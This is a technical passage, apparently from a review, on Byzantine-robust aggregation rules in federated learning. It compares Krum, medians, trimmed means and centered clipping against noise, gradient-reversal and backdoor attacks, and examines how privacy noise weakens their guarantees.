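Suppose C = 1 and the honest updates have norm 1. Each of the six attackers then contributes a noise vector of norm 1, whatever its σ. If the vectors are independent, their sum has norm about √6, and averaging over 20 clients leaves noise of norm 0.12. The honest clients contribute a signal of norm 0.7, so the SNR is about 33. Without clipping, the SNR was eight billionths for σ = 200 in a model with 100,000 parameters. If all six attackers send the same random vector, the noise has norm 0.3 and the SNR with clipping is about 5.

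Clipping does not remove the attackers' influence, and it works only if the threshold C suits the honest updates. If the honest updates shrink to norm 0.1 late in training and C stays at 1, the signal falls to 0.07 while the noise remains at 0.12. To avoid this, the server can set C each round to the median of the norms it receives, which lies within the range of the honest norms as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. Clipping also turns large additive noise into something close to replacement noise, because it shrinks the true update in the message by the same factor as the noise.

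### What the first proofs guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues proved more about Krum than that it rejects large noise. They call a rule (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if, for any f Byzantine vectors, its output A satisfies

g·E[A] ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0

and if the size of A, measured by its second to fourth moments, stays within limits set by the honest gradients. The first condition, that the server's step goes downhill on average, is the one that a single attacker can break under plain averaging.

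Krum meets the definition if 2f + 2 < n and

η(n, f) · r < ‖g‖,

where η(n, f) is a number that depends only on n and f and has nothing to do with the step size η:

η(n, f)² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2)).

For n = 20 and f = 6, this gives η(n, f) = √208, or about 14.4. The distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient must therefore typically be less than 7% of the true gradient's length. The condition limits only how much the honest gradients may differ from one another, not how large the attackers' vectors may be.

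A client can make its gradient more precise with a larger batch, since r falls as 1/√b. If the gradient of a single example typically deviates from g by as much as the length of g, a batch needs more than 208 examples to meet the condition. Later in training, when the gradient is a tenth as long and the deviation of a single example is unchanged, it needs more than 20,800. The convergence proof requires the condition to hold everywhere, so it does not cover a run with a fixed batch size if the sampling error stays constant while the gradient shrinks to zero.

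Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. The server treats a missing vector as zero. If six of the 20 clients send nothing, each of their zero vectors scores about 7(r² + ‖g‖²), because five of its 12 neighbors are also zero vectors, at distance zero. This is below the honest score of 24r² whenever r is more than about 0.64 times ‖g‖. Krum then chooses a zero vector and the model stops learning. The original proof guarantees progress only when r is below 0.07 times ‖g‖, far below the point where this failure begins.

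*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* proves the same kind of resilience for its three rules, and *Phocas* bounds the squared error of the trimmed mean, from which a similar condition follows. For 6 attackers among 20 clients, the conditions are:

| Rule | Largest f allowed for n = 20 | r must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8 | 0.069‖g‖ |
| Geometric median | 9 | 0.076‖g‖ |
| Mean around median | 9 | 0.085‖g‖ |
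| Coordinate-wise median | 9 | 0.27‖g‖ |
| Trimmed mean | 9 | 0.57‖g‖ |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a rule's position in the table reflects how tight its proof is more than how robust the rule is. For example, the proof for the coordinate-wise median bounds the largest of 14 squared errors by their sum.

*Phocas* also shows what happens if the attackers do their worst in every round. If Δ is the largest expected squared error of the rule's output, and the step size is constant and at most 1/L, then

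average of E‖g‖² over K rounds ≤ 2(F(w₁) − F_min)/(Kη) + Δ.

Unlike the floor under plain averaging with zero-mean noise, Δ does not depend on the step size, because a worst-case attacker can push the output in the same direction every round. The paper's bounds put Δ at 3.1r² for the trimmed mean, 22r² for Phocas and 444r² for Krum.

Because every bound depends on r, reducing the noise in honest gradients helps all the rules. Clients can do this without larger batches by sending a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) points out that whether the server or the clients compute the momentum makes no difference for plain averaging, which is linear, but does matter for a nonlinear rule. If a client's running average keeps 90% of its old value each round and the true gradient changes slowly, r falls by a factor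 of about 4.4 before the server applies the rule.

### The Gaussian attack test

In 2018, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested the rules from their papers *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* and *Phocas* against an attack in which 6 of 20 clients sent zero-mean replacement noise with σ = 200. They trained one network for 500 rounds on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with batches of 32 and a step size of 0.1. They trained a larger convolutional network for 4,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. They reported the results as accuracy curves averaged over ten runs.

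Plain averaging failed, but all the robust rules trained successfully, with tiny gaps between them. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, the geometric median and mean around median did as well as averaging without an attack, Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower, and Krum was slowest. In *Phocas*, the Phocas rule matched averaging without an attack, while the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum were slightly slower.

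This order roughly matches how much of the honest sampling error each rule leaves in the server's step. For normally distributed honest gradients and very large independent noise, the typical distance between the output and the true gradient is about:

| Rule | Error, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|
| Averaging of 20 honest gradients, no attack | 0.22 |
| Mean around median, Phocas, or Multi-Krum with m = 14 | 0.27 |
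| Geometric median | 0.32 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.38 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.39 |
| Krum | 1.0 |

The test was easy. If an honest gradient has norm 1, a typical entry in it is about 0.003, so the noise in each coordinate was almost 70,000 times as large. A server that discarded every update with a norm above 1,000 would have passed. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* also tested the medoid, the client vector with the smallest sum of distances to all the others. The medoid has no proven resilience, but the model still learned with it under the Gaussian attack, which the paper calls "weak enough" for it.

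The same papers show that an attack is much more effective when it has a consistent direction. In a second test, the six attackers sent the negative sum of all honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. The medoid failed this time, and the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean converged to bad solutions. Krum was slow but reached full accuracy, and mean around median and Phocas were unaffected. A rule's success against Gaussian noise therefore did not predict its success against an attacker who knew the honest gradients, but many later papers still used the Gaussian attack as a benchmark.

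### The cost when nobody attacks

The first version of Blanchard and colleagues' Krum paper contained only theory. They added experiments to the version published at the NIPS conference, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). The reviews NIPS published with it describe tests on MNIST and on spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. In the main test, honest clients computed their gradients from batches of only 3 examples. Krum did much better than averaging when a third of the clients were Byzantine, but one reviewer wrote that it "lags far behind simple averaging" when none were.

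The gap arises because Krum uses only one worker's gradient at each step. With batches of 3, that gradient is computed from 3 examples, while averaging over all n workers uses 3n. If nobody attacks, the error of Krum's step therefore has about n times as much variance as averaging. By the convergence bound for strongly convex losses, the server may then need up to n times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

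Another experiment in the paper measured this gap between Krum and averaging at round 500 for different batch sizes. A second reviewer noted that even with batches of 100, a client would have processed 50,000 examples by then, less than one pass through MNIST, so the experiment covered an early stage of training. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* found in a similar comparison that the gap narrowed as batches grew.

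The first reviewer quoted above voted against the paper, arguing that only someone certain of a very high failure rate would accept such a loss of accuracy. That objection applies to Krum but much less to rules that combine many gradients. In the 2018 tests without an attack, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and mean around median all performed about as well as averaging, and the coordinate-wise median was only slightly slower.

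Multi-Krum still discards honest gradients if the server sets f too high. If f is six and there are no attackers, it discards six honest gradients, which raises the variance of the server's step by 43%. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) prove a matching result for multi-Bulyan, a related rule with stronger resilience. Its speed is (n − f)/n of that of averaging, which is 70% in this example and close to 100% when f is small. The server also has to know f, and the second reviewer questioned how it could. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians avoid this problem because they do not use f.

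### How the guarantees have changed since

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) replaced the original definition of resilience with one that needs no assumption about how honest gradients are distributed. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set S of n − f honest vectors with mean x̄,

‖A − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the vectors xᵢ in S).

The coefficient κ measures the rule's error relative to the spread of the honest vectors, and a smaller κ is better. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all satisfy the definition for some κ.

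Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, study the smallest κ for which a rule meets this definition. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). They also prove upper and lower limits for Krum and for Multi-Krum with m = n − f, in versions that use one more neighbor per score than the original. Their formulas give the following values:

| | 6 attackers among 20 | 10 attackers among 100 |
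|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Krum | 1.8 to 10.2 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 3.0 to 7.8 | 0.5 to 2.6 |

For Krum, this is a large improvement on the 2017 proof. With 6 attackers among 20 clients, a κ of 10.2 limits the expected squared error to about 11r², where the earlier bound allowed 444r². This guarantees progress when r is below about 0.30‖g‖, instead of 0.069‖g‖. The new limit is within a factor of about two of the point at which six silent clients can stop Krum, and it depends only on the share of attackers. The original η(n, f) rises from 14.4 to 59 when the numbers of clients and attackers both increase fivefold, which implied that larger federations needed more precise gradients, but this was a weakness of the proof rather than of Krum itself.

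The result is less decisive for Multi-Krum, because its range overlaps Krum's and the theorems therefore do not prove that it is more robust. Its upper limit is never higher than Krum's, which fits the preference for Multi-Krum in practice. But with 6 attackers among 20, its lower limit is also higher than Krum's, and Krum might be better in the worst case. Multi-Krum's advantage is clearer against large noise, because it then averages all the honest vectors instead of picking one.

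Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. But *Supplementary proofs*, a 2019 technical report on the AggregaThor system, had already claimed to prove convergence and a weaker form of resilience for Multi-Krum. The 2026 paper is better seen as the first to bound Multi-Krum's κ.

In hindsight, the weakest assumption behind these rules is that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) shows that when data differ between clients, the existing rules can fail to converge even without an attack. Suppose 11 of 20 hospitals have no patients with a certain disease, and their gradients are zero for a parameter that matters only for diagnosing it. The coordinate-wise median of that parameter's gradient is then zero in every round, so the model never learns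 about the disease from the other nine hospitals.

The paper's remedy, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups and passes the group averages to the robust rule. These averages differ less than individual updates do, but a single attacker can spoil a whole group. If twenty updates are split into groups of two, six attackers can spoil six of the ten averages, so the server can tolerate fewer attackers than before.

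*Fixing by Mixing* replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, itself included, before applying a rule. Combined with a standard rule, this gives the best possible order of resilience for clients with different data, as long as fewer than half are Byzantine. It also removes Krum's main disadvantage against large noise. The 14 nearest vectors to any honest vector are the 14 honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest vector with the honest mean. Mixing also shrinks a noise vector to about a fourteenth of its length, but at σ = 200 it is still far from the honest mean. Krum therefore returns the honest mean, and its typical error falls from r to 0.27r.

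## Why small coordinated perturbations displaced large noise, 2019 to 2026

Robust aggregation rules filter out noise that is much larger than the sampling error of honest gradients, and smaller independent noise does little harm. In 2019 two papers showed that attackers can still ruin a model with messages that stay close to the honest ones, provided the messages all push in the same direction. Researchers then came to regard Gaussian noise as a weak attack.

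### Why direction matters more than length

Suppose 6 of 20 clients attack a model with 100,000 parameters. The true gradient g and every vector the attackers send have norm 1.

| What the six attackers send | Norm of their sum | Push along g in the average of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| independent noise | 2.4 | ±0.0004 |
| the same noise vector | 6 | ±0.0009 |
| −g | 6 | −0.3 |

Independent vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the sum of f of them with norm 1 has a norm of about √f, while f identical ones sum to a norm of f. Direction makes a bigger difference, because a random vector of norm 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of only 1/√d along the gradient, which is 1/316 here. Together, these effects make the push from −g about √(fd), or 775, times as strong as the push from independent noise. Each noise vector would need a norm of 775 to match it, and robust rules would discard a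 vector that large or limit its effect.

The gap widens over time because the push from noise changes sign at random. If the gradient keeps its direction for 100 rounds, random pushes typically add up to 10 times a single push, while consistent pushes add up to 100 times.

The damage that noise does in the other 99,999 directions depends on the length of the noise vectors, which is what robust rules limit.

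### The two attacks of 2019

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits the normal variation between honest clients, which makes a parameter value one standard deviation from the mean look normal. The attackers estimate each parameter's mean and standard deviation from the clients they control, then all send the mean shifted by z standard deviations. They don't need to see honest updates, as long as all clients draw their data from the same distribution. The shift is small in each round but always has the same sign, so it accumulates.

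Krum performs poorly against this attack. If r is again the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one, then with z = 1 the attack vector is also at distance r from the true gradient, and its squared distance to an honest gradient is 2r², the same as between two honest gradients. The six attack vectors are identical, so five of the 12 squared distances in each one's Krum score are zero. Each attack vector therefore scores 14r², compared with 24r² for an honest gradient, and Krum selects one of them.

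Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 clients. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the clients attacked with z = 1. The model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, and the reported losses are relative to that figure:

| Aggregation rule | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan (repeated Krum, then a trimmed mean) | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

Every robust rule did worse than plain averaging, which dilutes the attackers' shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. Baruch and colleagues still advise against plain averaging because a single attacker could break it with one large vector.

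The same approach can plant a backdoor, which random noise cannot. Twelve of the 51 clients used changes of at most 0.2 standard deviations to teach the CIFAR-10 model to assign images with a bright square in one corner to a class they chose. The backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of marked images under the three robust rules and on 7% under plain averaging.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack that reverses the gradient. All attackers send −ε times the mean of the honest gradients, for some positive ε. The paper argues that robust aggregation rules guarantee only that the output is within some distance of the honest mean. The gradient shrinks as training converges, and once it is shorter than that distance, the output can point in the opposite direction, so the update can increase the loss.

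The most damaging ε depends on the aggregation rule, and against Krum it is small. The six silent clients described earlier, whose missing vectors the server treats as zeros, are the case ε = 0. With six attackers among 20 clients, Krum selects an attacker's vector when r exceeds about 0.64(1 + ε) times the norm of g. This threshold is 0.71 times the norm for ε = 0.1 and about 7 times the norm for ε = 10.

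Large values work better against the coordinate-wise median. In Xie and colleagues' example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1. The median is still an honest client's value, even though the attackers' values are far outside the honest range. Attackers can move the median further when the honest values differ more.

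The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 clients, with 11 attackers against Krum and 12 against the median, close to the most that each rule allows. Krum failed for small ε and even for ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. The median failed for positive ε and stopped making progress when the attackers sent zeros.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* as ḡ + ζa, where ḡ is an estimate of the true gradient and ζ sets the strength. In the first attack, a is the vector of standard deviations, up to sign. In the second, a is −ḡ, so ζ = 1.1 gives −0.1ḡ. Additive noise has the same form, except that each attacker draws a new random vector a in every round.

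### Noise and reversed gradients under the same rule

Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of attack directly in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks*. They trained a small network on the MNIST digits with 50 honest clients and 20 attackers. The Gaussian attackers sent the honest mean plus noise of variance 30. The other attackers sent the honest mean multiplied by −3 or −2.5, which is the *Fall of Empires* attack with a large ε.

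Honest clients computed their gradients from a single example, a batch of 50, or a single example with a correction called SAGA. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Averaging, one example | Geometric median, one example | Geometric median, batch of 50 | Geometric median, SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 92.3 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 36.3 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
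| −3 times the honest mean | 0.11 | 0.03 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| −2.5 times the honest mean | 9.9 | 26.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 |

Under plain averaging, noise did less damage than multiplying the gradient by −3 or −2.5. With −3, the attackers contribute −60g against the honest clients' 50g, so the server's update increases the loss and the model's accuracy ends up far below the 10% it would get by guessing. With −2.5, the two sums cancel and the model learns nothing.

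The geometric median removed the effect of noise, but a reversed gradient still ruined training when honest clients used one example each. This is because twenty large independent noise vectors pull the geometric median only about 0.09r from the honest mean, in a random direction, while twenty identical vectors can pull it about 0.44r. If the identical vectors point against the gradient, the server's step reverses once r exceeds about 2.3 times the norm of g, which happens easily with single-example gradients. A batch of 50 makes r about seven times smaller, and accuracy under the −3 attack rose from 0.03% to 90.3%.

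### Variance-reduced gradients

Attackers can hide malicious updates within the spread of the honest gradients. A better aggregation rule can't entirely prevent this, because the error coefficient κ has a minimum above zero for every rule. Larger batches reduce the spread, but a batch of 50 takes 50 times as much computation as a single example.

SAGA reduces it more cheaply. Each client stores the most recent gradient it computed for each of its examples. In every round it picks one example at random and sends

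new gradient of that example − stored gradient of that example + average of all stored gradients.

The client then replaces the stored gradient with the new one. On average, the message equals the client's full gradient. As the model converges, the old and new gradients become nearly equal, so the first two terms almost cancel and little sampling error remains. On IJCNN1, a dataset with 22 features, Wu and colleagues measured the variance of honest clients' messages at about 0.1 when each gradient used one example, 0.01 with batches of 50, and 0.001 with SAGA.

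The drawback is memory use. In the MNIST test, each honest client held 1,200 examples and the network had about 40,000 parameters, so each client had to store around 48 million numbers.

The ranking of rules also depended on the attack. In separate tests that combined SAGA with different rules, the geometric median did best under Gaussian noise, while Krum did best under both reversed-gradient attacks. Krum had an advantage because it was given the exact number of attackers.

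### Momentum and centered clipping

A server can also use the fact that the same clients attack round after round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that rules that ignore earlier rounds cannot reach the optimum under attack, even on strongly convex problems. The remaining error is at least proportional to the share of attackers times the sampling variance.

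Suppose, for example, that each update is a single number. In one federation, all 20 clients are honest and each sends 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.1. In another, 14 honest clients always send 0, so the true mean is 0, but six attackers imitate the first federation by varying how many of them send 1. The imitation is nearly perfect, because the first federation produces more than six ones in only about one round in 400. If the server ignores which client sent which number, it cannot tell the two federations apart, and its estimate of the mean must be off by at least 0.05 in one of them. Tracking each client across rounds would soon distinguish them, because 14 clients in the second federation never send a 1.

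Karimireddy and colleagues use client momentum to bring in this history. Each client sends a running average

m = (1 − β)·(new gradient) + β·(previous m).

Momentum averages out much of the honest sampling error. With β = 0.99, r falls by a factor of 14. A consistent shift does not average out, so one that used to match the honest spread now stands out. Attackers can shrink their shift to match the new spread, but it then does less damage. Noise is also harder to hide, because fresh noise at the old honest scale is now several times longer than an honest client's error.

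The server combines these averages by centered clipping. It starts from its previous output v, clips each client's difference from v to a length τ, and adds the average of the clipped differences to v:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

Centered clipping limits only the difference between each client's update and the previous round's output, whereas ordinary norm clipping limits the length of the whole update. This difference is much smaller than the whole update when the clients use momentum. With n clients and a clipping threshold of τ, f attackers can contribute at most fτ/n to the new output in one clipping step, however large their vectors are.

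With a suitable robust rule and step size, the bound on the average squared gradient norm falls as √((1 + f)/(nK)) over K rounds, up to constants, where f of the n clients are attackers. Two attackers among 20 clients would therefore triple the number of rounds needed. But the proof for centered clipping covers at most 10% attackers and contains a constant of 4,000, so it is a poor guide to the length of a real run. The proof also assumes that the attackers stay the same throughout. If they can change every round, the error remains even for rules that use history. Momentum is therefore better suited to hospitals that take part in every round than to phones that the server may select only once.

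In the main experiments, 25 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Momentum generally helped every rule, and under both 2019 attacks, centered clipping performed nearly as well as training without an attack. The paper's main text gives 11 attackers for *Fall of Empires* and 5 for the other attacks, but its appendix gives 11 for all of them.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested Gaussian noise only in the appendix, with 4 of 10 clients sending noise of standard deviation 10⁸. They compared centered clipping with Safeguard, another defense that uses history. Safeguard expels suspicious clients only after the round in which they first misbehave, so it applied their first noise vectors to the model. This produced undefined numbers, and training never recovered. Centered clipping with τ = 100 withstood the attack even without momentum, because the four attackers together could move the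 output by at most 40.

### Later comparisons

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2023) applied variance reduction to training without a server. One hundred participants exchange models with their neighbors, and each moves every coordinate of its own model a fixed amount toward the neighbor's value. A neighbor that sends noise with a standard deviation of 100 therefore has no more influence than one that sends a slightly different model.

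Twenty participants attacked by sending either noise or their own model multiplied by −4. The training data was split at random. Ordinary decentralized training failed under both attacks, while all the robust methods did well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Variance reduction helped more on Fashion-MNIST, where the honest gradients were noisier.

The March 2025 tests by Xia and colleagues, in which 2 of 10 clients attacked, used identically distributed data. The proposed defense is an optimization method called PDMM. Each client minimizes its own loss plus a penalty for departing from a vector the server has sent it, and the server and client both keep correcting for past disagreement. PDMM's leads over Federated Averaging in test accuracy, including the three given earlier, were:

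| Attack | Data | With a server | Without a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal | MNIST | 56% | 37% |
| Sign reversal | Fashion-MNIST | 37% | 40% |
| Gaussian noise | Olivetti faces | 8.75% | not stated |

Because the attacks stopped before training ended, final accuracy partly reflects how well each method recovered. Xia and colleagues did not compare these methods with Krum or any other robust rule. PDMM's server takes a plain average of the clients' messages, so Blanchard and colleagues' lemma still applies to it. Xia and colleagues claim resilience only if the noise or the number of attacked rounds is limited.

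### When client data differ

If hospitals treat different patients, their gradients differ even without sampling error. Larger batches, momentum and SAGA do not remove these differences. In Wu and colleagues' error bounds for the geometric median, the remaining error is proportional to 4(V_in + V_out) for ordinary gradients and 10V_out for SAGA, where V_in is the variance within clients and V_out is the variance between them. The bound for SAGA is therefore lower only if V_out is less than two thirds of V_in.

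Noise can do more harm when clients' data differ than when they are identically distributed. Suppose honest gradients have a sampling error of length 0.5 but typically lie a distance of 2 from the overall mean because clients hold different data. Additive noise of norm 2 then doesn't look unusual. If the server averages all 20 updates, six attackers add a variance of 6 × 4/400 = 0.06, about seven times the 0.009 from the honest clients' sampling error. With identically distributed data, noise that blends in can add at most 43% to the variance from honest sampling error. The differences between honest clients don't add variance this way because they are the same in every round and cancel out when all clients take part.

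An agreed shift is still worse than noise of the same length. It moves the average by 0.6 in the same direction every round, while the noise moves it by about 0.24 in random directions. These figures are theoretical. Peng and colleagues ran tests in which each participant held images of only one class, but the attackers all copied one honest participant's model instead of sending noise. Two methods based on trimmed means failed under that attack.

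### The case for still testing noise

The usual argument for taking noise seriously is that an attacker can use it without knowing anything about other clients or coordinating with them. By contrast, the attackers in *Fall of Empires* know the honest mean, and those in *A Little Is Enough* control several clients and coordinate what they send. But some tests of Gaussian noise also assume an informed attacker. Wu and colleagues, for example, center their noise on the honest mean, which a client acting alone would not know.

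The argument is weaker than it seems when the attacker is deliberate. A client can reverse its own update, as in the tests by Peng and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, without knowing anything about the other clients. Six clients that do this don't need to communicate, because their gradients all estimate the same vector, so the reversed gradients point in roughly the same direction. Replacement noise takes less effort only in that the attacker needs no data and does no training.

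The argument for testing with large noise is much stronger for accidents than for attacks. Baruch and colleagues list faulty communication, numerical errors and crashed devices as innocent causes of bad updates. A broken device's errors aren't aimed against the gradient, so large random values model them better than a coordinated attack does. Safeguard failed after a single round of noise, which shows that a defense designed for patient attackers can still miss this simpler case.

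## How honest privacy noise weakens robust rules, 2021 to 2026

The guarantees for robust rules depend on how far honest updates lie from the true gradient. Larger batches, momentum and variance reduction help by shortening that distance. Privacy noise lengthens it, and the effect grows with model size. Estimates of how much robustness this costs changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023.

### The variance-to-norm condition

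The variance-to-norm ratio is the typical distance r between an honest gradient and the true gradient, divided by the norm of the true gradient. The first proofs for robust rules require this ratio to stay below a limit k, which depends on the rule and on the numbers of clients and attackers:

r / ‖g‖ ≤ k.

Guerraoui and colleagues worked out in 2021 what happens to this condition when honest clients add privacy noise. The noise is independent of the sampling error, so the two variances add up. If the noise has standard deviation s in each of d coordinates, the condition becomes

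√(r² + ds²) / ‖g‖ ≤ k,

and for the Gaussian mechanism the new term is

ds² = 8dG² ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²).

In the best case, the honest gradients have no sampling error and the true gradient has the maximum norm G. Even then, the condition can hold only if

b ≥ √(8d ln(1.25/δ)) / (kε).

G cancels out because tighter clipping shrinks the noise and the longest possible gradient by the same factor. Only a smaller model, weaker privacy or a rule with a higher k reduces the minimum batch size.

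Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) has the highest k of the rules that Guerraoui and colleagues compared in their experimental setting. It averages the group of n − f vectors whose two most distant members are closest together. Finding that group is feasible only with a handful of clients.

Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that MDA would need a batch of more than 5,000 for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters. That figure is roughly the square root of the number of parameters, d, without the constants. The last column below includes them, for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶ per step and 6 attackers among 20 clients.

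| Rule | k | What the condition requires as d grows | Minimum batch for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.069 | b grows as √(nd) | 1,500,000 |
| Mean around median | 0.085 | b grows as √(nd) | 1,300,000 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.27 | b grows as √(nd) | 400,000 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.57 | f/n is at most of order b²/(d + b²) | 190,000 |
| MDA | 0.82 | f/n is at most of order b/(√d + b) | 130,000 |

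For MDA and the trimmed mean, the server can keep the batch small if it tolerates fewer attackers. With batches of 50 and the same privacy level, MDA's condition allows at most about one Byzantine client in 6,000.

The large minimum batch comes partly from loose proofs. A tighter bound by Bareilles and colleagues lowers Krum's minimum batch to about 360,000. But that bound still depends on the total variance of honest updates, so the batch must grow with √d.

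### The error after many steps

For strongly convex losses, Guerraoui and colleagues also bound the error after T steps. They assume only that the rule meets Blanchard and colleagues' definition of resilience at every step. The expected gap to the minimum loss is then of order

d ln(1/δ) / (T b² ε²).

Without privacy noise, the error still falls as 1/T but does not grow with d. Under the formula, doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps needed to a quarter and halves the number of examples processed.

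The upper bound follows from the descent inequality, in which privacy noise adds ds² to the expected squared length of the server's step. Guerraoui and colleagues derive the lower bound for a rule that always returns one honest client's gradient. Training with this rule amounts to estimating a mean from T noisy observations, and a standard statistical limit gives the minimum error. Averaging all the honest gradients would reduce the noise variance by a factor of n − f, so the lower bound does not apply with the same constant to every rule.

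The factor d also appears in private training with plain averaging and no attackers, so the theorem reflects the effect of privacy noise more than a conflict between privacy and robustness. The theorem also fixes ε for each step. If ε has to cover the whole run, the noise variance must grow in proportion to T, which cancels the 1/T.

### A test with 69 parameters

Guerraoui and colleagues tested the combination on a small problem, a logistic regression that detects phishing websites from 68 features. They trained it on 8,400 examples for 1,000 steps. Five of the eleven clients were Byzantine, and the server used MDA. The Byzantine clients used either the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, with a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, or the one from *Fall of Empires*, sending −0.1 times the estimated gradient. The researchers ran each setting five times.

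With batches of 50, the model reached its minimum loss within 100 steps when there was only an attack, and within 50 steps when there was only privacy noise. With both together, MDA protected the model noticeably less well. With batches of 10, privacy noise hampered training even without an attack. With batches of 500, the model reached the same loss and accuracy under noise and attack as it did without them.

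The condition is sufficient for resilience but much stricter than necessary. For 5 attackers among 11 clients, MDA's k is 0.42. With batches of 500, the condition can hold only if ε is above 0.42, and even then it fails once the gradient shrinks. Training succeeded even though the condition was not met.

Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledge this and call the conflict an "antagonism" rather than a strict impossibility. They still consider a batch size of 500 unreasonable for a problem that needs only 10 without noise or attackers. They also found that accuracy declined gradually as privacy noise increased.

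### Convergence to a neighborhood of the minimum

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, an October 2021 follow-up by the same group, proves that no rule can meet the exact variance-to-norm condition once honest clients add any privacy noise. The condition must hold wherever the true gradient is non-zero, but near a minimum of a smooth loss the gradient becomes arbitrarily small while the noise stays the same size, so the ratio exceeds any limit. Even a batch size of 1.5 million does not meet the condition throughout training.

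The paper therefore requires the condition only where the gradient norm is above some floor h. With a step size of 1/√t in step t, the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T steps is then at most

max{h², O(ln T/√T)}.

Training is thus guaranteed to bring the gradient norm down to about h, but no further. The following floor is high enough for the guarantee to hold:

h² = (1/k²) · [8G²d ln(1.25b/(mδ)) · (1/(m(e^ε − 1)) + 1/b)² + v²].

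Here m is the number of examples in a dataset that all clients share, and v² is an upper limit on the variance of a single example's gradient. The floor rises in proportion to √d when privacy noise dominates. Larger batches lower the floor, but only to a level set by m and v.

The noise is smaller than in the first paper because clients draw each batch at random. An observer cannot be sure that a given example was in the batch, so less noise achieves the same ε. With 60,000 examples, a model with 79,510 parameters, a clipping threshold of 2, ε = 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's formula gives a noise vector about 6 times as long as the longest clipped gradient for a batch of 50. Without random sampling, it would be about 270 times as long. With random sampling and a batch of 1,000, it is about 0.8 times as long.

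The experiments used a network of this size and 15 clients, 3 or 6 of them Byzantine. The group varied the batch size, privacy level, attack and aggregation rule over 2,160 runs of up to 300 steps each. On Fashion-MNIST, the network reached 84% to 85% accuracy without noise or attackers, and close to 80% with privacy noise alone, at most batch sizes.

Attacks made the batch size matter much more. In the harder settings, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 to match what private training without attackers achieved with about 50. In the hardest setting, with 6 attackers using *A Little Is Enough* and ε = 0.05, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500. In the easiest setting, with 3 attackers using *Fall of Empires* and ε = 0.2, all the rules performed about equally well.

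These values of ε again cover a single step. Simple addition gives a total of 15 for 300 steps even in the strictest setting.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation lets clients add less noise, but it also stops the server from comparing their updates.

In the basic method from *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia, 2020), each client sends only a plus or minus sign for each parameter, and the server follows the majority, so an attacker gets one vote per parameter however large its noise is. On MNIST, the model reached 98% accuracy when 20% of clients sent noise with a standard deviation of 200, and 94% when 40% did. Plain averaging did not converge in either case.

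In the private version, honest clients add noise to their signs and encrypt the result, so the server can decrypt only the sum. Attackers who multiplied their signs by 5,000 prevented convergence even when they made up 1% of the clients in a round.

The private version adds both encryption and noise, and the encryption seems to contribute more to the loss of robustness. Kerkouche and colleagues took that loss as a sign of a possible fundamental trade-off with differential privacy. Their bandwidth figures imply a network of about 1.7 million parameters. With 100 clients per round and ε of about 0.2, which is stricter than in any of their tests, an honest client's noise would have a standard deviation of about 130 per parameter. A server that could read individual messages would therefore easily notice values of 5,000.

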